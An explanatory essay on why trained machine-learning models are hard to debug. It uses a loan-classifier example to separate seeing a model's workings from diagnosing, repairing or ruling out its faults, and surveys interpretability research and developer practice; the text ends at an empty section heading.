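# Why machine-learning systems are hard to debug: seeing a model's workings versus diagnosing or ruling out its faults

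## What debugging requires and what a trained model provides

Debugging means finding out why software fails and changing it so that the failure stops. The usual methods rely on a person having written the software as a series of steps. In machine learning, a developer instead supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large collection of numbers until the system's outputs match the examples reasonably well. The result is called a model. Credit scoring, image recognition, translation and chatbots all use models of this kind. The people who build them can read every number inside, but they often cannot say why a model got a particular case wrong, correct the mistake without affecting other cases, or show that it will not recur.

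Much research tries to close that gap by looking inside models, and some of it produces vivid pictures of what individual parts respond to. Researchers disagree about how much these pictures help a developer deal with a specific error. Comparing models with an ordinary program makes the disagreement clearer.

### Debugging a written program

Suppose a lender uses a program to decide on loans. The lender's policy requires at least 24 months in the current job. A programmer swapped two digits, so one line of the program is

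`if months_in_job < 42: refuse`

A woman with 30 months in her job, a good income and few debts applies. The program outputs a refusal, and she complains.

Ko's textbook chapter *Debugging* separates three things here that people would call "the bug". The defect is the wrong piece of code, here the 42. The fault is the wrong state that the defect produces while the program runs, here a condition that comes out true for someone with 30 months. The failure is the behaviour that breaks the requirements, here the refusal. A programmer sees the failure and has to trace it back to the defect.

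Debugging begins with reproducing the failure. The programmer enters the woman's details again and gets the same refusal. This requires a record of the inputs and a program that behaves the same way each time. The programmer then changes the inputs to narrow down the cause. Raising her income or clearing her debts changes nothing, but setting her months to 42 produces an approval.

The programmer can locate the defect by working backwards from the line that produced the refusal to the lines that supplied its values, then to the lines that supplied theirs, and so on. Ko points out that this search is certain to reach the defect if the programmer checks every upstream cause. It works because written code consists of separate pieces that pass values in a known order.

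Andreas Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, treats explaining a failure as experimental science, with hypotheses, predictions and tests. His worked example is a small sorting program that receives the numbers 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. After a few wrong or partial guesses, Zeller suspects that the sorting routine receives a list length of 3 when the list holds two numbers. He pauses the program there, changes the 3 to a 2 and lets it continue, and it prints the right output. Zeller reserves the word "diagnosis" for a theory that explains earlier failures and predicts later observations. In the loan program, the diagnosis is that the 42 should be a 24. It predicts that the program will wrongly refuse everyone with 24 to 41 months, including people who have not applied yet. The prediction covers future applicants because the code is, in Zeller's words, "the common abstraction across all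 possible program runs".

The repair is to type 24. This works only if nothing else in the program depends on that number. The programmer then reruns old test cases to check that nothing else broke, a practice known as regression testing. Zeller warns that a successful fix does not show that the program is correct, because other defects may remain. Fixes can also be wrong. Ko cites a study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems in which 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never read the source files they changed.

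### What training produces

Now the lender replaces the program with a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, trained on 100,000 past applications and the decision each received. The old program made those decisions with the 42 still in it, so the classifier ends up refusing the same people. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) describes this general pattern, in which programs are learnt from data and their bugs result from faults in that data.

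Say the classifier is a small neural network. It takes 20 numbers about each applicant, such as months in the job, income and debts. These feed a layer of 100 units, which feeds another layer of 100, which feeds a single output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. An output above 0.5 means approval. There are 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 12,100 weights, not counting the constant that each unit usually adds. The weights stay the same for every applicant, while the activations change.

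Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs past applications through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the recorded decisions (the squared difference is a common choice). For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The procedure then updates all the weights together:

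new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It repeats this many times. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the same procedure and observe that even designers with full access to it might not understand how the network learns. Developers normally finish by testing the model on examples they kept out of training. In the lender's case, those examples contain the same wrong decisions, so the classifier passes the test.

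The 42-month employment cut-off is a property of the whole calculation, and no single weight or line of code corresponds to it. The months figure enters through 100 weights, each unit in the first layer combines it with 19 other inputs, and the second layer combines the units' outputs. The cut-off may therefore be 41 months for one applicant and 45 for another with larger debts. The code only carries out the multiplying and adding, and much the same code would serve a network that sorted photographs.

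Some debugging steps still work after this change. A developer can reproduce the refusal by feeding in the same 20 numbers, and can find roughly where the output flips by varying the months and holding everything else fixed, without looking at any weights. Locating the defect is the first step that becomes difficult. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, a lecture he gave as a director of research at Google, Peter Norvig (2017) said that he can isolate a bug in a traditional program to one module because its inputs were good and its outputs were bad. A bug in a learned system can't be isolated this way because "everything affects everything now".

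Explaining a fault is also harder, because the cause could be in the training records, the choice of inputs, the settings of the training procedure, or the library that runs the procedure. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, gives this range of possible locations as a reason such systems are difficult to fix. In this case, the right hypothesis concerns the records. Someone studying the weights might never find it, though someone who remembers the old program might do so in an afternoon.

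To repair the classifier, the lender can correct the old decisions and train it again. That may well work, but it can change all 12,100 weights and therefore any decision the classifier makes. Existing regression-testing techniques are not enough to check such revisions, according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). According to *DeepFix* (2026), which presents a debugging tool, many developers lack a full mental model of the training process and rely on trial and error.

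*Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) describes debugging behaviour encoded in weights as hardly possible for humans. That seems about right for the loan classifier if debugging means finding the faulty weight and editing it. But the claim is too strong if debugging includes any way of removing the error, because correcting the records also works when somebody knows to do it.

### Four abilities that come apart

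The loan example involves four different abilities, and discussions of "understanding" a model tend to run them together.

Visibility is the ability to observe or picture some part of how a model works. The lender has plenty of it, because a developer can print all the weights and the 201 activations that the woman's application produced.

Diagnosing a specific error means identifying its cause well enough to predict when the error will occur. The printout does not give the developer a diagnosis. Nobody could readily tell from its several thousand numbers that an applicant with 41 months will fail and one with 46 will pass, let alone that a typing mistake in a retired program is to blame.

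Repair means removing a specific error without causing others, and a correct diagnosis does not guarantee it. Suppose the developers trace the cut-off to the old records and can predict whom it will affect. They adjust some weights until the model approves applicants with 30 months, but then discover that it also approves applicants with unmanageable debts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, that even when researchers at the frontier of the field have identified a mechanism and confirmed its role by experiment, they cannot automatically control the behaviour it produces.

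Preclusion means establishing that a behaviour will not occur over a stated range of inputs. The lender might want assurance that the classifier approves every applicant who has at least 24 months in the job, no debts and an income above some figure. Retraining on corrected records might fix every known case and so appear to repair the fault, but 20 inputs allow far more combinations than anyone can test. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. With the written program, a programmer could come close to settling the question by reading a few lines.

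Developers can reach a later stage without completing the earlier ones. Varying the inputs made the refusals fairly predictable with almost no visibility into the model's workings. A developer can also discard a faulty model, train another and find the error gone without learning its cause.

### Tools for looking inside

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. Interpretability researchers use both to try to explain what models learn and how they compute their outputs.

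Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, an attribution method might assign a large negative score to months in the job and a small positive one to income. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture. One family of methods computes how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Barez and colleagues describe the scores as evidence of which inputs mattered, not of how the network used them.

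In interpretability work, a feature is instead a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The loan classifier might have a pattern that appears for people who change jobs often. Such patterns rarely match single units, which often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into a large number of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to a single concept. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or have no causal effect on the output.

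A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The lender could train a probe to guess whether an applicant is over 60, even if age isn't on the form. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the loan decision may or may not depend on it.

Steering changes a model's output by adding or subtracting a pattern in its activations as it runs. A developer could subtract the job-changing pattern and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. This is the closest equivalent to Zeller's technique of halting a program and correcting a value by hand. It gives causal evidence, while a probe gives only correlation. But an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

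Developers often use these tools to look for a spurious signal, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. If one of the lender's branches happened to serve mostly wealthy customers, its branch code would be such a cue. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a similar medical case, in which a model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real in the records, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away from them.

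### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of the field, connected opacity with debugging in *Deep Learning* (2018). The paper raises ten concerns about networks with many layers, including that they are not transparent enough and that they are difficult to engineer with.

Programmers give the parts of ordinary software names that people can interpret, such as "last_character_typed". A network's developers can identify its millions or billions of parameters only by their position, such as the activity of a given node in a given layer of a given module. Marcus grants that researchers have made strides in visualising what individual nodes contribute, but he writes that networks as a whole remain something of a black box. He thinks transparency could be crucial for debugging when a network has to work inside a larger system. He also calls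 opacity a potential liability in financial trading and medical diagnosis, where users may want to know how a system reached a decision, and he cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on how it can lead to serious problems of bias.

In discussing engineering, Marcus cites Norvig's 2016 observation that machine learning as yet lacks the transparency, debuggability and incrementality (the ability to build and change a system in small steps) of classical programming. It gains a kind of simplicity but faces deep challenges in achieving robustness. Marcus adds a remark by the researcher Léon Bottou that aircraft designers build complex systems from simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. At a November 2017 seminar of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), Marcus said that machine learning "is hard to debug, revise, and verify",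 as MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) records. The three verbs correspond fairly well to diagnosing, repairing and ruling out faults.

The point about names seems weaker than the rest. If someone renamed every variable in the loan program v1, v2, v3 and so on, debugging would be slower, but it would still work. Some line would still compare v7 with 42, and changing that line would fix the error. The network has no such line, which is Norvig's point about isolation, and this matters more than its lack of labels. It also explains why a picture of one node may not help a developer much. A developer who knows that the node responds to short employment still does not know how its activation combines with the others to produce a refusal.

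Citing Lipton, Marcus writes that how much opacity matters "in the long run remains unclear", and he allows that it might not matter if systems are robust and self-contained enough. He also does not want to abandon deep learning, which he describes as one tool among many.

In 2017, Norvig doubted that looking inside a model was the best way to find bias. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a talk in Sydney in which he imagined a lender refusing a loan and citing insufficient collateral. That might be the true reason, or the real one might be the applicant's skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Someone who examines decisions across a wide variety of cases can see a bias that no single decision reveals. This is a strong point about detecting bias, but a lender who learns that something is wrong and roughly whom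 it affects still has to find the cause.

### Transparent in one sense, opaque in others

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that a deep network, though called a "black box", is "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense. Anyone with access can inspect all its weights, and a computer can carry out all its calculations. But people generally don't know what those numbers mean in terms of the model's subject matter, such as applicants and their jobs.

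The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. As *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes it, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". This makes opacity relative to a person and a date, so better tools could reduce it. Opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant. The lender's developers know all 12,100 weights but do not know which facts about them account for the refusal.

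Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds and argues that a system can have any one of them without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data.

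Creel grants that, at least in smaller networks, a person could trace every neuron's response to a new input and so work out the final answer. That person would still lack functional transparency, because they would not know how the learned algorithm produces the answer. Creel also points out that knowing the algorithm and the code will not reveal a bias caused by how people collected the data. The loan classifier's cut-off arose this way.

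Lipton draws different distinctions. He asks whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive explanation, and whether anyone understands the training procedure well enough to say in advance that it will succeed. He argues that written rules have no automatic advantage on the first question, because an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

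An example from Creel supports him. Cosmologists relied on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, with human-written source code. Errors in the integration step of both packages went unnoticed until scientists ran the same model through each and compared the results. Although people could read the code, it took this black-box comparison to expose the errors. The contrast between classical programming and machine learning is therefore less sharp for large programs than the loan example suggests. Still, once the cosmologists knew something was wrong, there were coding errors to find and correct.

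Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more broadly in *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, that transparency is not enough to know how a system works and govern it. They say people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to do both.

Marcus left open the question of when opacity matters, and Duede offers a partial answer. He describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An attribution method then identified three geometric quantities as the most important, and the mathematicians used these to form a conjecture. They didn't need to explain the network, because any theorem would rest on its own proof. In Duede's view, opacity is a problem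 when people treat an output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. A loan refusal is usually a decision of this kind, and no later proof checks the output behind it.

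## Theory: why visible parts do not identify a fault

The lender's developers could print every weight and activation and still not find the mistake behind a refusal. There are six general reasons for this. Some concern the network's parts, and others concern training or the standard people use to judge the result, so progress on one may not help with the others.

### One unit can serve several concepts

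The superposition hypothesis could explain why single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the units, and these directions overlap, so the network represents more features than it has units.

Suppose one layer of the loan classifier had only two units but needed three features. Training could place them 120 degrees apart, like the arms of a three-pointed star. Each pair of numbers gives the activations of the two units when only that feature is present:

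- A, frequent job changes: (1, 0)
- B, large debts: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C, a recent house move: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by that feature's corresponding number and adding the results. For an applicant with only feature A, the reading for A is 1. The reading for B is 1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5, although the applicant has neither. The network can remove these false readings by setting negative totals to zero.

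Combinations of features are harder to read. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features reads only 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an applicant with none of them. The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together, and the hypothesis includes that condition.

An activation of −0.5 in the first unit could come from debts or from a house move, and a developer can't tell which from that unit alone. Switching the unit off would stop the network using job changes, but it wouldn't be safe, because it would also cut the readings for debts and house moves from 1 to 0.75.

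Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which leaves room for directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two features can disturb each other much less than in this example. Studying larger parts doesn't avoid the mixing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that bigger components of language models also mix concepts and that some representations may span several layers. The cause of the mixing is less certain than the mixing itself. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and mixed units can arise even in a network with enough units for every feature.

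### Removing a cause may change nothing

Researchers often use ablation to test whether a part matters. They remove the part, or replace its activations with those from an unrelated input, and see whether the output changes.

Suppose the refused woman's income and low debts add 3 to her score, and two separate paths through the network each subtract 4 because she has only 30 months in her job. Her total is 3 − 4 − 4 = −5, and the classifier refuses anyone below zero. Removing either path alone raises her total to −1, which is still a refusal, so a developer who removes one path at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both raises it to 3 and she is approved, but to find such combinations the developer may have to search the 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three that the classifier's 200 hidden units form.

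Language models behave similarly. They produce text by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of units that processes the result. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the scores from the final total. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a part contributes directly to the scores and compare that with how the scores change when they remove it.

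McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Later blocks that normally lowered the score of the model's answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in that score.

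Their paper uses a small equation to show how a backup could go unnoticed. The output is y = x + f, where x is the main path, with a normal value of u, and f is the backup. If f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise, then removing x leaves the output at u. The backup contributes nothing when the main path is working normally, so a developer who ranks parts by their contribution would have no reason to suspect it.

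Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the repair as 0.3. Repair occurred across the models, but it was usually partial, varied a great deal between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling, which is hardly a backup. Before scoring the tokens, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to shrink that measure, which increases the effect of the remaining contributions on the scores.

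Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that nothing switches on. In their account, the compensating parts oppose the main signal all along, and ablation merely takes away what they were opposing. They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false, by weakening the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. Their formula for another part's contribution to the answer is

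contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main true-or-false signal (1 in normal running, 0 with the signal removed, −1 with it reversed). The term "own" is what the part contributes independently of that signal, and γ is a fixed number, negative for a part that opposes the signal. This formula gives a straight line as λ changes, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. γ also tended to be larger in size for parts whose weights lined up more closely with those carrying the signal.

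If that holds more widely, developers might be able to predict compensation from the weights before removing anything, but the evidence so far comes from two narrow tasks and from activations within their normal range. None of the three studies focused on errors. McGrath and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues used prompts that the models answered correctly, while Rushing and Nanda measured the score of the correct token, whether or not the model preferred it. The same arithmetic could preserve a wrong answer, as with the two loan paths, but these experiments don't show how often this happens.

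### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up one problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change and the developers retrain the model, the weights on all the other inputs may change too. The same can happen if they add or remove an input, choose different training examples or adjust the training settings.

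The update rule for weights shows why. Take a model simpler than the loan network, which only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the loss is the squared difference, the slope for one weight is

slope = 2 × (output − recorded decision) × that weight's input

The output depends on every input and every weight. If the lender corrects how it records months in the job and retrains the model, the outputs change, and so does the slope for income. The weight on income can therefore change even though the income figures are the same.

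Overlapping inputs make this worse. If salary and tax paid rise and fall together, a model may rely on each about equally. If the lender then drops the tax column and retrains the model, it will probably rely more on salary. Most applicants would get the same decision as before, but someone with a high salary and unusually low tax could get a different one.

This makes faults harder to diagnose as well as to repair. When a retrained model stops making an error, the developer's correction may not be the reason. Sculley and colleagues suggested training separate models and combining their outputs, but warned that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors overlap more with the other models' errors. They also recommended monitoring predictions for changes.

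The slogan is based on experience of running such systems, not on measurements, and many of the changes will be too small to matter. It also concerns retraining, so it doesn't rule out editing a few weights in a finished model and leaving the rest alone.

### Models with equal test scores can differ

Retraining can change a model's behaviour even if the developers fix nothing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test examples but behave differently in use.

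In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same code and the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged about 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, they averaged about 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The models were hard to tell apart by their ordinary test scores, even though some handled pixelation noticeably better than others. A faulty training record or line of code can't explain that difference, because all 50 models had the same data and code.

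Sellam and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of the language model BERT trained with different seeds, so that people could check whether a finding applied to the training method or just to one model. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts accuracy on new kinds of data very well across a wide range of models, with some exceptions. Test scores can therefore still be informative despite underspecification. But a score is an average, and someone debugging a specific error needs to know how the model performs on a specific group of inputs. The 2020 figures also don't show how large the effect of underspecification is in current models.

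### Several explanations can fit one network

Even if developers keep one trained network and never change its weights, more than one explanation of how it produces its outputs may fit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations and assumptions together allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

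Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched it exhaustively for circuits, which are parts of a network that account for one behaviour. A circuit had to produce the right outputs with the rest of the network removed, and 85 did so perfectly. The researchers then labelled each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. Each circuit could be labelled in 535.8 ways on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

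The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

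Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a comparable result in GPT-2, an old but real language model. The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found one small subnetwork that could do this alone, then searched for another, penalising any connection the first had used. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and each scored 100%. With either one cut out, the rest of the model scored about 46%, which is no better than guessing. With the two loan paths, by contrast, removing one left the output unchanged. A sceptic might still object that a search over more than 30,000 connections could assemble a subnetwork that works alone without showing how the whole model does the task.

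Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave a partial reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. They also trained small models that used two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. So several circuits need not mean several mechanisms, and repeating the search can show which connections are stable. Makou and colleagues still advise against treating any single circuit as the mechanism.

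The ambiguity has already caused trouble in research. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly right. Some methods also produce explanations for networks that have learnt nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that models with random weights scored above 80% on a test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researchers had placed no limit on how complicated the translation between activations and algorithm could be, which made these scores possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison.

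From a pragmatic point of view, it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, as long as each helps people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. However, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail on the real goal.

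For debugging, that condition seems right. One explanation of the loan classifier might be that it refuses everyone with under 42 months in the job, and another that it refuses them only if they have some debt. If every test case has some debt, both explanations fit. But they predict different outcomes for a debt-free applicant with 30 months in the job, so a developer who picks the wrong one has the wrong diagnosis. Having two explanations does no harm if they predict the same outcome for every applicant and every possible repair.

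### Often nobody has written down what counts as a fault

The lender could check the refusal against a written requirement of 24 months in the job. Nobody has an equally exact rule for which photographs show a pedestrian or which of two translations is better. People often use machine learning for such tasks because they can't write the rule.

Labelled examples then take the place of a specification, and the labels may be wrong. The loan classifier was at fault because it matched its records. In another case, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, a single feature from a sparse autoencoder tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset. A developer who trusted those labels would have counted some of the feature's correct readings as errors.

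A complete account of the mechanism wouldn't settle such questions. If the classifier gives weight to an applicant's postcode, the calculation is the same whether the lender's policy allows or forbids it.

This argument has limits too, because programmers often debug ordinary software whose requirements are incomplete. Partial rules can also be useful. The lender could require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, other things being equal, without defining a good decision in general. Incomplete requirements matter most when trying to rule out faults, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove.

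### What features and circuits answer

Interpretability researchers reply to the first of these arguments that better parts to look at than single units may exist. They have found some and tested them by intervention. In one such circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B the model's most likely next token is C. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They acknowledge that success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

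Sparse autoencoders, which researchers built to deal with superposition, describe activations as a sum of feature directions, each with a strength of zero or more. In the standard version, training minimises

reconstruction error + penalty × total strength of the active features

In the three-pointed star, the activations (0.5, 0.87) fit A and B at strength 1 each. They also fit A and B at strength 2 each with C at strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty favours the first description because its strengths total 2 instead of 5. The penalty can therefore separate mixed features when the activations alone fit more than one description.

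It can also favour the wrong answer. A fourth direction, halfway between A and B, would describe the same activations with one feature at strength 1. If job changes and debts often occur together, the autoencoder may learn this merged feature even though later layers of the classifier use the two separately.

Full-sized autoencoders have related problems. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. They also note that two autoencoders trained with different seeds often share fewer than half their features, so the identifiability problem applies to autoencoders too. Autoencoders can also lose much of the original computation. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, its performance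 fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across five models. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but they were also largely the same for unrelated tasks, which makes them too coarse for debugging one kind of error. Circuits made of single units were specific to a task but varied between its examples, so a circuit found in one case of an error may not cover the next.

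Sparse autoencoders partly answer the superposition argument, and experiments with planted behaviours measure how much that helps an auditor. Sparse autoencoders don't remove redundancy, although graded interventions may make it more predictable. Repeated circuit searches reduce the identifiability problem without solving it. Entanglement and underspecification arise in training, so listing a finished model's features doesn't prevent either, though comparing the lists from two models with equal scores might show how the models differ. A list of features also can't supply a missing specification, such as which applicants a lender ought to approve.

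## How developers trace faults in practice

Despite these obstacles, developers look for the causes of errors and sometimes find them. Evidence about their methods comes from interviews with people who build models and from post-mortems, which are reports companies publish after something goes wrong. Interviews cover ordinary practice but rely on what people say they do. Post-mortems, which describe real faults in more detail, are the companies' own accounts of their failures.

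### What people who build image models say they do

For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 data scientists and engineers from 17 organisations. All had at least three years' experience, though four had built image models only a few times. The researchers asked each person to imagine taking over a model from an intern who had left. The model sorted photographs into five kinds of room, to help blind people understand the spaces they live in, and the company wanted to know whether it was ready to use.

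Participants saw the model's overall accuracy, a table showing which rooms it confused with which, and sample photographs with its answers. The researchers had chosen these materials to hint at several faults. The intern had collected polished, high-resolution photographs from the web, while users would take everyday pictures with simple cameras. Every living room in the training photographs had a television. The model got only one of the sample kitchens wrong, calling it a dining room, and that kitchen was the only one with stools.

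Most participants tackled the most frequent mistakes first. Only two worried about the mismatch between the web photographs and users' own pictures. About three-quarters of those with more experience of image models discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer raised the subject. The most experienced usually began with the network's design and training settings. They would try several versions and keep the best, without a particular theory of what was wrong, and study the contents of the photographs only as a last resort.

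Participants formed theories about the photographs. Someone might suspect, for example, that the model treats stools as a sign of a dining room. A direct test would hide the stools in the misclassified kitchen to see whether the answer changes. Only three of the 18 participants described tests of this kind. One, who wondered whether the model recognised kitchens by the colour white, said they would hide everything that wasn't white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. The usual approach was to make a correction, retrain the model and see whether it improved. This takes longer and tests the theory less well, since the correction may not be what removed the error.

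Almost all the participants cared about what the model had learnt to rely on, but heat maps were nearly the only interpretability tool anyone mentioned. Some used them to look for objects the model wrongly relied on. Experts also judged from a map's general shape whether a network had learnt anything sensible, and took very small highlighted areas as a sign that it had fitted its training examples too closely. Most participants used the maps to explain a model's performance to others, such as clients. One pointed out that a highlighted table is hard to interpret, because kitchens and dining rooms both have tables. Another stopped looking at heat maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy.

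Balayn and colleagues attribute the low use of research interpretability tools to a lack of awareness, so it isn't evidence that developers have rejected them. None of the participants had taken a course that taught a method for handling model failures. Still, unfamiliar tools had little appeal, and the least experienced participants couldn't think how to use the heat maps the researchers showed them. Balayn and colleagues also noted that almost nobody had rigorously checked whether explanations help with debugging.

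The study is limited because participants had no running model to work on, so the interviews record only what they would plan to do. The 18 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own network, also can't represent the whole profession. Developers of language models may work quite differently.

### Two weeks to find one design choice

Trial and error can be slow even when the fault is in something that a person designed. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes seven commercial projects, using accounts from people who worked on them. One team was building a weather forecasting system with a national meteorological agency. Part of the system compressed weather data and then reconstructed it, but the reconstructions had very poor resolution. The team ran several hundred experiments with different networks over two weeks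 before it found the cause.

The cause was pooling, which replaces each block of neighbouring values with a single value, such as their average. Pooling in 8 × 8 blocks, for instance, turns 64 values into one. The team pooled the data too aggressively before the network encoded it. The lost detail never reached the later layers, so further training could not enable them to restore it.

Anyone could have read the line of code that set the pooling, but the team had difficulty identifying it as the cause because blurred output could also have come from too little training, poor data or a network that was too small. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), who present a visual debugging tool in *iNNspector*, observe that an error in a deep network often has no definite connection to its source. Arpteg and colleagues blame the delay on a lack of easy debugging tools. A simple look inside the network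 might well have helped here, since displaying the data before and after each step would probably have shown the detail disappearing at the pooling.

In another of the projects, a network valued property for several Swedish banks. While tidying the code, someone accidentally switched on a setting that shuffled the data, and the network's performance fell sharply. The team lost several days finding and fixing the mistake. The shuffle setting and the pooling step, like the 42 in the loan program, were each in a specific place where someone could correct them.

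In a third project, a network predicted how much oil or gas a well would yield. Before drilling a hole that would cost over $1 million, the engineers wanted to know why the network had made a particular prediction. The developers estimated how sensitive the output was to each geological measurement. This gave the engineers a general view of what the model responded to, but they needed to know whether to trust it at one spot. The estimates couldn't account for places where the data were poor, and the engineers remained highly reluctant to drill without other evidence.

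### The goblin habit

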